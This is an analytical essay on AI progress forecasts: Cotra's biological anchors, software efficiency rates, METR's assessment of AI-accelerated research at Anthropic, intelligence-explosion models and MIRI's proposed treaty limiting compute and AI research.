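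Genewein and colleagues partly agree, since they expect true shifts to come in response to a ceiling. But most past changes of method came before the old method had reached one. Vaswani's team published the Transformer about a year after Google started moving its translation service to LSTMs, when there was little sign that LSTMs had reached their limit. OpenAI likewise released o1-preview three months before the newspaper report that Toner recalls about its trouble scaling up pretraining. That report came out in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3. Toner adds that researchers at these companies see much of their job as finding new things to scale. They also have the compute to do so, because most of it goes to research rather than final training runs.

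Those techniques worked with what the companies already had. Reasoning training, for example, starts from a pretrained LLM, so companies could adopt it without discarding theirs. Alexander's claim is more plausible for a method that would make existing models worthless, but there has been no such case since LLMs became a business. Even then, a new company with no LLM to protect would have good reason to try the method early.

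The "few months of confusion" also seems optimistic. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which wouldn't be necessary now. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), however, warns that new algorithms also have to work well on existing hardware and fit into existing software, and that progress could take many years if it depended on a major conceptual breakthrough. Developers have since made large gains without such a breakthrough, mainly through reasoning training.

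The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to dramatic acceleration, and gives a historical precedent for each. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easier discoveries. New methods sped up progress in DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible. It lists a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs as one possible cause of stagnation, and includes significant breakthroughs in the acceleration scenario. So a new paradigm might come late or never, and if it does come, it may change the rate of progress, as it did for DNA sequencing and superconductors.

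Even if Alexander is right about the trend and capabilities improve smoothly, safety could suddenly worsen. In his scenario, companies that already own enormous numbers of chips adopt an unfamiliar kind of AI within months, and it starts at the level of capability LLMs had reached. The companies would have spent years learning to test and control LLMs, and might have only those months to find out which of their methods still worked.

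## The biological anchors forecast: how far a discovery moves the date

Even if breakthroughs come often, the danger from each one depends on how much sooner it brings a harmful capability, and that depends on how fast AI was improving anyway. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a well-known forecast of when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, called it the "most informative" forecast of its kind on Cold Takes. Cotra predicted the growth of AI spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well, but she badly underestimated how quickly software would improve.

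### From the brain to a date

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra first estimated how much calculation a human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much. The training estimate depends on how far ahead the AI has to plan. A system that gets feedback on its success within a second needs much less training than one that has to wait a year, so she did separate calculations for short, medium and long tasks. She also considered other "anchors", including all the calculation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, and took a weighted average.

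She then projected how much developers would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable when developers can buy enough effective compute to meet the requirement. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP, around twelve orders of magnitude less than the requirement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives her median date as 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036.

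### The number that was wrong

Cotra assumed that software would improve by about 1.3x a year. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. She lowered this rate because image recognition is a narrow problem that researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody had a transformative model to improve. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the forecast.

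Scott Alexander compared the forecast with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a review by John Crox. The 2.8x figure below is the ratio of the other two figures in its column.

| | Expected yearly growth | Observed yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Software | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three-quarters of the error in effective compute. Slightly under a third of the software error came from Cotra's decision to lower the rate, and the rest came from relying on AlexNet. Alexander explains that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

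Alexander calls Cotra's date "twenty years too late". Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which had the same error about software but allowed for AI speeding up research, gave a median of 2043. Crox updated the model and got 2030. The new growth rates on their own moved the date by only five or six years. The rest of the change came from a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do, so the full 13-year difference overstates the effect of the software error.

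Some early readers had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the software estimate rested on one paper about image classifiers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra had made her final forecast too confident by using single numbers instead of ranges. But that critic also expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, which would have made her date even later.

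The 3x rate also includes better data and the growing benefit of larger Transformers, a design that was already three years old when Cotra made her forecast, so it doesn't show that she underestimated new techniques. The NanoGPT speedrun's rate, which leaves both out, is about 1.6x a year, almost the same as the 1.7x from Hernandez and Brown, her main source. Their estimate may have been roughly right about how fast researchers invent better algorithms. Cotra underestimated the gains from better data and larger training runs.

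Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened, and that reasoning models were too small a change to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. But Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late. He had argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had 30 years to find something better, so the true date was probably earlier.

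Cotra has moved her dates earlier several times. In 2022 she changed her median to 2040. By October 2025 she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that within a couple of years AI systems would be barely able to do AI research without people. She thought they would matter more to the research than people do about two years later, and that people would only slow it down a year after that, around 2031. That November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that extending the latest acceleration would give superintelligence within a year, though this is an extrapolation of a trend and not a new median.

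### Turning efficiency gains into years

A simple formula shows why the software rate matters so much:

years to target = log10(gap) / (log10(compute growth) + log10(software growth))

The gap is the effective compute the target needs divided by that of today's best system. Suppose the gap is 10^4 and training compute grows 5x a year, as it has for frontier language models. For software progress, the table uses Cotra's rate and two of the later estimates described in the section on GPT-2.

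| Software growth per year | Years to target | Time saved by a one-off 10x discovery | Time saved by a one-off 1,000x discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.9 | 15 months | 44 months |
| 3x | 3.4 | 10 months | 31 months |
| 10x | 2.4 | 7 months | 21 months |

If ordinary software progress is 3x a year, a tenfold discovery saves about ten months and a thousandfold discovery about two and a half years. Scaling alone would take 17 months to produce a tenfold gain, but the discovery saves less time than that because ordinary software progress would have produced part of the gain anyway. The faster AI is already improving, the less any one discovery changes the date. Uncertainty about the ordinary rate matters as much as a thousandfold discovery, since the forecast dates at 1.3x and 10x a year are also about two and a half years apart.

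The size of the gap matters too. Over twelve orders of magnitude, the expected growth in effective compute of 3.6x a year gives 22 years and the observed 10.7x gives 12. Correcting only the software rate removes eight and a half of those ten years. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

A discovery can also remove warning even when it saves little time. With software at 3x, the gap falls from 10^4 to 10^3 in about ten months. A thousandfold discovery any time after that would close the rest of the gap in one step. If it came after two years, it would bring the target forward by only 17 months, but nobody would see the intermediate systems that would otherwise have been built in that time.

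### Discoveries that the formula gets wrong

The formula treats a discovery as a fixed multiple, but the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute, roughly as C^0.39. Imagine a new method with the same kind of advantage over today's methods, but which is no better than they are at the size of today's largest training runs. Each year of compute growth would then count 1.39 times:

4 / (1.39 × 0.699 + 0.477) ≈ 2.8 years

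This saves about eight months, nearly as much as a one-off tenfold gain. Over a gap of 10^12, it saves almost two years, while the tenfold gain still saves ten months. A small group with a thousandth of the compute would probably reject such a method, because at that scale it would be about 15 times less efficient than the method they already had.

The formula fails if no amount of scaling would get the old method to the target, because there is then no finite gap to put into it. Byrnes believes this is true of LLMs and superintelligence. In that case, reaching the target at all depends on the discovery. Cotra had listed this kind of progress separately, as a breakthrough that turns an impossible training task into a feasible one. Davidson's 2023 model excludes it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, AGI in that model is reached by improving and scaling current approaches, "not by discovering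 new algorithmic paradigms."

Someone who is unsure whether current methods are enough can combine the two cases. Suppose there is a 70% chance that current methods reach the target in 3.4 years and a 30% chance that they never do. In the second case, suppose that the missing method has a 4.5% chance of being discovered each year, as Byrnes's forecast implies, and reaches the target as soon as it is discovered. The median is still 3.4 years, which doesn't reflect the possibility that a new method is necessary, but there is a 19% chance that the target has not been reached after ten years.

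The wait could also be longer if Alexander is right that companies won't switch while LLMs keep improving. Shah and colleagues point out that the industry has built its data centres and trained its engineers for the current approach. They concede that the rising cost of scaling gives companies a reason to switch to a cheaper method.

### When better algorithms depend on compute

So far the calculation has assumed that software improves at its own rate whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite in their November 2025 forecast. They predict METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

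time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So if companies halve the growth rate of all their research compute, their software progress also halves, and the time horizon grows half as fast.

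In the earlier example, halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale reduces it from 5x to about 2.2x a year. If software still improves 3x a year, the target moves from 3.4 years away to 4.8. If software growth is halved in the same way, the target moves to 6.8 years away.

In the second equation, a higher A makes further progress harder, so a sudden discovery slows the progress that follows. If β is 1 and software ordinarily improves 3x a year, a tenfold lead from a discovery shrinks to fourfold after one year and twofold after two. If the target was 3.4 years away, the discovery brings it forward by about one month instead of ten. A lead that shrinks this way is plausible for a trick that other researchers would soon have found anyway, but much less plausible for a new paradigm, which may open up its own supply of easy improvements.

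Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and time horizons by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The relationship was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They call this evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

In OpenAI's own projections of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. Extending the old trend gives a one-month time horizon in 2029, but the slowdown moves it to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delays are also longer if returns to compute are diminishing, as the levelling off might indicate. A one-week horizon would then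 arrive seven years late instead of two.

The biggest assumption is that labour doesn't limit progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But that check assumes a company's research staff grows 1.6x a year. The model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems supply the labour and improve software ever faster on the same hardware.

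### The dates after a year of faster progress

The 2029 and 2033 dates start from a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, and that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly three or four more doublings away. At the four-month pace, models would reach it between June and October 2027.

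The estimate is uncertain because METR has few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Even so, the one-month milestone could easily come before the slowdown starts, and the four-year delay would then not apply to it. Longer tasks and higher reliability could still be delayed. The 80% reliability figure matters more for replacing people, since a system that fails half the time needs someone to check it.

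None of this tests the central claim that slower compute growth would slow everything else, because the slowdown hasn't happened. But the compute projections have changed in both directions. The forecast assumes that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at the old rate, but Wiblin notes that the rental price of an H100 rose 50% in the months after December 2025. However, AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, which lets them spend more.

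The evidence on what drives software progress is mixed. METR's investigators found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence that more labour can double the pace without being limited by compute. That counts against the assumption that software progress simply follows compute, though Davidson thinks a compute limit may still appear later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in compute for experiments probably caused much of the acceleration, which would support Whitfill's model.

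The answer moves the date by years even if nobody finds a new paradigm. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends current growth in compute and algorithms under deliberately conservative assumptions, and puts the near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives much more weight to AI speeding up its own development, and forecasts AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027. On the simple formula with software at 3x, a discovery would need to provide a several hundred thousand-fold gain to bring the date forward by those five years.

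## AI systems that do AI research

Much of the gap between the forecasts for 2027 and 2032 comes from different assumptions about how much AI systems will speed up the research that improves them. If they can do that research well, the number of human researchers will no longer limit the search for better methods. A company can run another copy of a trained AI researcher on any spare chips, while educating a human one takes decades. Scaling today's models would also produce new techniques by itself, since a larger model would be better at inventing them, and any resulting breakthrough would be due to both scaling and new techniques.

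More copies of a model may add less than more research groups would, though, because the copies have had the same training and probably have the same blind spots. A million copies looking for a new paradigm might be closer to one very fast researcher than to a million rivals. But one very fast researcher is what a company needs for work that consists of trying thousands of small changes.

### Tasks that a program can check

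METR's time horizon is the most common measure of how much of this work models can do. METR gives models a large set of tasks, times skilled people on many of them, and fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the chance of success on a task three times as long as the horizon is 25%.

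Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The measure is least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

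Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The success of a new research direction is also hard to define and slow to confirm. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks of this kind.

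Most of the tricks that made GPT-2 cheaper to train were small changes that a program could test in minutes, and current models are good at that kind of work. Dropping recurrence altogether in 2017 and committing a large training run to chains of reasoning in 2024 were larger departures from existing methods. The evidence that automated research would speed up software progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would discover new paradigms.

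### Anthropic at twice its old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has had at a company using AI to do AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

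The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

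The result also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and that the trend was the same before and after it.

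In the earlier example, a target that needs 10^4 times today's effective compute was 3.4 years away. If the doubling is real and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the doubled pace brings the target to 1.7 years away. That saves as much time as a one-off discovery worth 100 times the compute, whereas reasoning training was worth about ten times. A change in the pace of research can therefore matter more than any single technique that researchers have measured since the Transformer, even if nobody can identify the breakthrough that caused it.

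METR's staff guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. They thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is plausible and suggests that the redacted material includes things worth copying. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a few techniques with large effects or many with small ones. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

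In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the policy's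 early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and their employer has good reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

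Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Doubling labour while compute stays the same speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. If labour and compute rose together and jointly produced the 80% that METR credits to AI, labour's share would be 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts labour's share at under half, and says that the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

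This conflicts with METR's claim less than it seems to, because METR ruled out growth in *training* compute, and the compute used for experiments is a separate budget. AI also arguably caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile. Still, Tadepalli's distinction matters if the supply of chips stops growing, because on his account a large part of the acceleration would then go away.

### Forecasts that moved by a year or more

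The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to METR's assessment within a week. It had already been revising its forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August instalment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

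By November METR's figures had surprised the group. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. Lifland and colleagues then forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in several ways. The term means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

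| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

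*Research taste* is the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth doing. The last date moves later when the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, which would not surprise METR, most of their dates would move later together. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed a test, for reasons the group was still trying to work out. The group's forecasts have also missed in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an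 estimate they later raised to 75%. They now think the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz mentions that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Experts had recently expected much less, which is a reason to take the new data seriously but also not to trust the next extrapolation too far.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

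None of this shows that a model can have an idea that researchers have missed. The mathematics of autumn 2026 does.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^3 operations by the method taught in school. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 2.25, finding a faster method in October and a proof in November that no method can do better. OpenAI's models also found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. They reduced the number of operations from about n log n to about n√(log n) and proved that this is the limit for the usual kind of circuit.

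These results went beyond recombining textbook steps. The models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof used a completely new construction. Like the Riemann proof, these results count against Byrnes's expectation that LLMs would remain helpful tools.

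Would such results make AI itself cheaper? Training a Transformer consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so the question is a natural one. For matrices 10,000 wide, the difference between n^3 and n^2.25 is a factor of

10,000^0.75 = 1,000

if each method has the same constant in front. It almost certainly doesn't. Theorists' fast methods have tended to carry constants so large that they only win on matrices bigger than anyone will ever use, and chips are built around the ordinary method. The gain for the Fourier transform is smaller, about 4.5-fold at a million points before constants, and most LLMs don't use the transform at all. No published work shows that either result makes AI training cheaper.

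AI systems have made small improvements to how AI models are trained. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs write and test programs, had sped up one part of the code for training its Gemini models by 23%. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

### When better software speeds up the search for better software

In the simplest model, one number, r, determines whether AI systems can set off a software intelligence explosion without new hardware. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Once AI does the research, better software also increases the amount of research done per year, because the same chips can run more or faster AI researchers.

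Suppose a company has done one unit of research so far, and its AI systems initially do another unit a year. In each round, the systems double the total and then switch to the improved software. The first three rounds need 1, 2 and 4 units of work, but the systems get faster after each one.

| Round | Length if r = 0.7 | Software efficiency afterwards | Length if r = 1.3 | Software efficiency afterwards |
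|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.6 | 12 months | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6 | 9.7 months | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3 | 7.9 months | 14.9 |

With r at 0.7, research gets harder faster than the AI systems doing it improve, so software growth falls from 1.6x a year in the first round to 1.4x in the third. With r at 1.3, it rises from 2.5x to 3.9x. If r stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into little more than five years. That is impossible, so r must eventually drop below 1 as researchers run out of inefficiency to remove, though a great deal could happen before it does.

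Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024), which covers several kinds of software, gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for some other fields, such as image recognition, are above 1. For AI as a whole, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

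The range is so wide because r is a ratio of two growth rates that nobody can measure well. If research effort doubles every year, then software progress of 3x a year implies

r = log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.6

whereas the 1.6x a year from the NanoGPT speedrun implies 0.7. Researchers also disagree about what to count as effort. Counting the compute spent on experiments as well as people's time makes effort grow faster, which lowers r. And if part of the recorded gain came from larger training runs, a company whose hardware stays the same can't expect to repeat it.

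### Thousands of researchers sharing the same chips

The main objection to an explosion is that experiments need hardware. A thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips would have a thousandth of the compute each, and running the researchers takes chips away from the experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, if research compute is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by only 2^0.55. The loop then speeds up only if 0.55 × r is above 1, so r has to be above about 1.8, and the 1.3 in the table is no longer enough.

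The history of the Transformer strengthens the objection. The largest measured gains came from methods that become more valuable with scale, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would never reach the scale at which the next such method becomes worth using.

The statistical evidence is split. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can substitute for compute. They found that it can in their basic model, but not once they account for useful experiments getting bigger as leading models do. The two results imply opposite answers to the question in the paper's title.

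Researchers can test an idea on a series of small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. Companies do this routinely, and better software lets them get more from each small run. But extrapolation works best when researchers already know which details matter, and Kaplan's team used it to arrive at the wrong split of computing power between parameters and training text.

Another reply is that better judgement saves compute. If researchers now learn something useful from one experiment in ten, and AI could raise that to one in three, the same chips would produce more than three times as many useful results. This seems to me the most promising reply in principle, though also the one with the least evidence behind it.

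In the typical run of the AI Futures Project's filtered model, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of METR's staff, who found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed.

Better data is a third way round the limit. Producing it takes a lot of thought and relatively little experimenting, so developers could use plentiful AI labour to do it. The gains might be large, because much of past software progress came from data. Developers would still have to train models on the new data to learn which of it helped.

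Anthropic's experience over the year is also some evidence here. Davidson splits the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third slightly stronger. A shortage of compute would weaken the second. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. But Anthropic's research compute was growing throughout, so its experience can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

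Ho concludes in his 2026 essay on software progress that dependence on compute makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Tadepalli's argument supports the same conclusion. The AI Futures Project expects the feedback loop of AI improving AI to take hold within about a year, while Davidson writes that it "could go either way". Ho's position fits the evidence best, because every measured speed-up so far has come with more chips. It offers limited comfort, since Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without this feedback loop, and he doubts that anyone could cope with that pace.

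Automated research would at first favour the companies with the most chips, since they could run the most AI researchers and experiments. A new paradigm found this way would probably appear inside one of these companies, and outsiders might not hear of it for months. It could still spread through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model. Fewer others could use a stolen recipe if it needed a lot of compute.

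## Proposals to restrict research as well as compute

Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, so most plans for slowing AI start with a limit on the compute used in a training run. Better methods and data keep raising what a developer can do with a fixed number of FLOP, so the limit gets weaker every year unless governments lower it or slow the research.

### How long a cap lasts

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP when the largest runs use about 10^26. The ban sets developers back by a factor of 100. If efficiency then grows by a factor of g each year, they can do with 10^24 FLOP what 10^26 permits today after

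log 100 / log g years.

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is right.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Years until the cap permits what 10^26 FLOP permits today |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | Ho's guess for all stages of training | 2 |
| 3x | The usual figure for pretraining | 4 |
| 2.23x | Gundlach's earlier total of 6,930, spread over 2012 to 2023 | 6 |
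| 1.57x | Patel and Han's experiment on small models | 10 |
| 1.3x | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 18 |

The faster rates may suit this question better because models trained with 10^26 FLOP already exist, and a developer under the cap could learn from their outputs. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher estimates catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year. At those rates, a capped developer would match today's best models in about 14 to 20 months, though surpassing them would take longer.

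### The agreement drafted at MIRI

A month before publishing that estimate, Scher helped write a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

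Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

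The cap is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 from scratch again, since that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict which capabilities a given amount of compute will produce, and to leave some margin for better algorithms.

The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, many of which anyone can already download. Reasoning training in 2025 took close to that amount. R1-Zero's eight days of reinforcement learning would have used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if DeepSeek's chips had run as fast as they did in pretraining. But training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need approval.

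Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, because developers who can't use more compute can still find better algorithms. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink to a third of their size each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. The researchers doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and don't want them to try. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might also need so little hardware that their compute limits would not stop it. Byrnes fears this, and the system he imagines could be trained in 23 days on ten H100s, fewer than the 16 that anyone could own without inspection.

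The Transformer's history supports the argument for restricting research as well as compute. Vaswani's team trained their smaller model with about 1/3,000 of the compute at which the treaty would require approval, so a compute limit alone would not have affected the Transformer's invention.

The ban would cover research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments could extend it to new paradigms that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They would exempt safe work on particular applications, such as self-driving cars.

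To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

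The researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their proposed treaty. They also worry that the treaty relies too heavily on AI continuing to need a lot of compute.

One of their warnings has become more pressing since 2025. They wanted a halt before AI could do much AI research, because automated researchers could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people run existing models, which is more invasive than controlling training. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the stage of automated research has begun. Automated research also weakens the plan for enforcement, since interviews and whistleblowers only work while people do the research.

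### AI 2040: more compute and fewer new algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to compute. It describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it "the least bad plan we currently know of" when they released it in July 2026.

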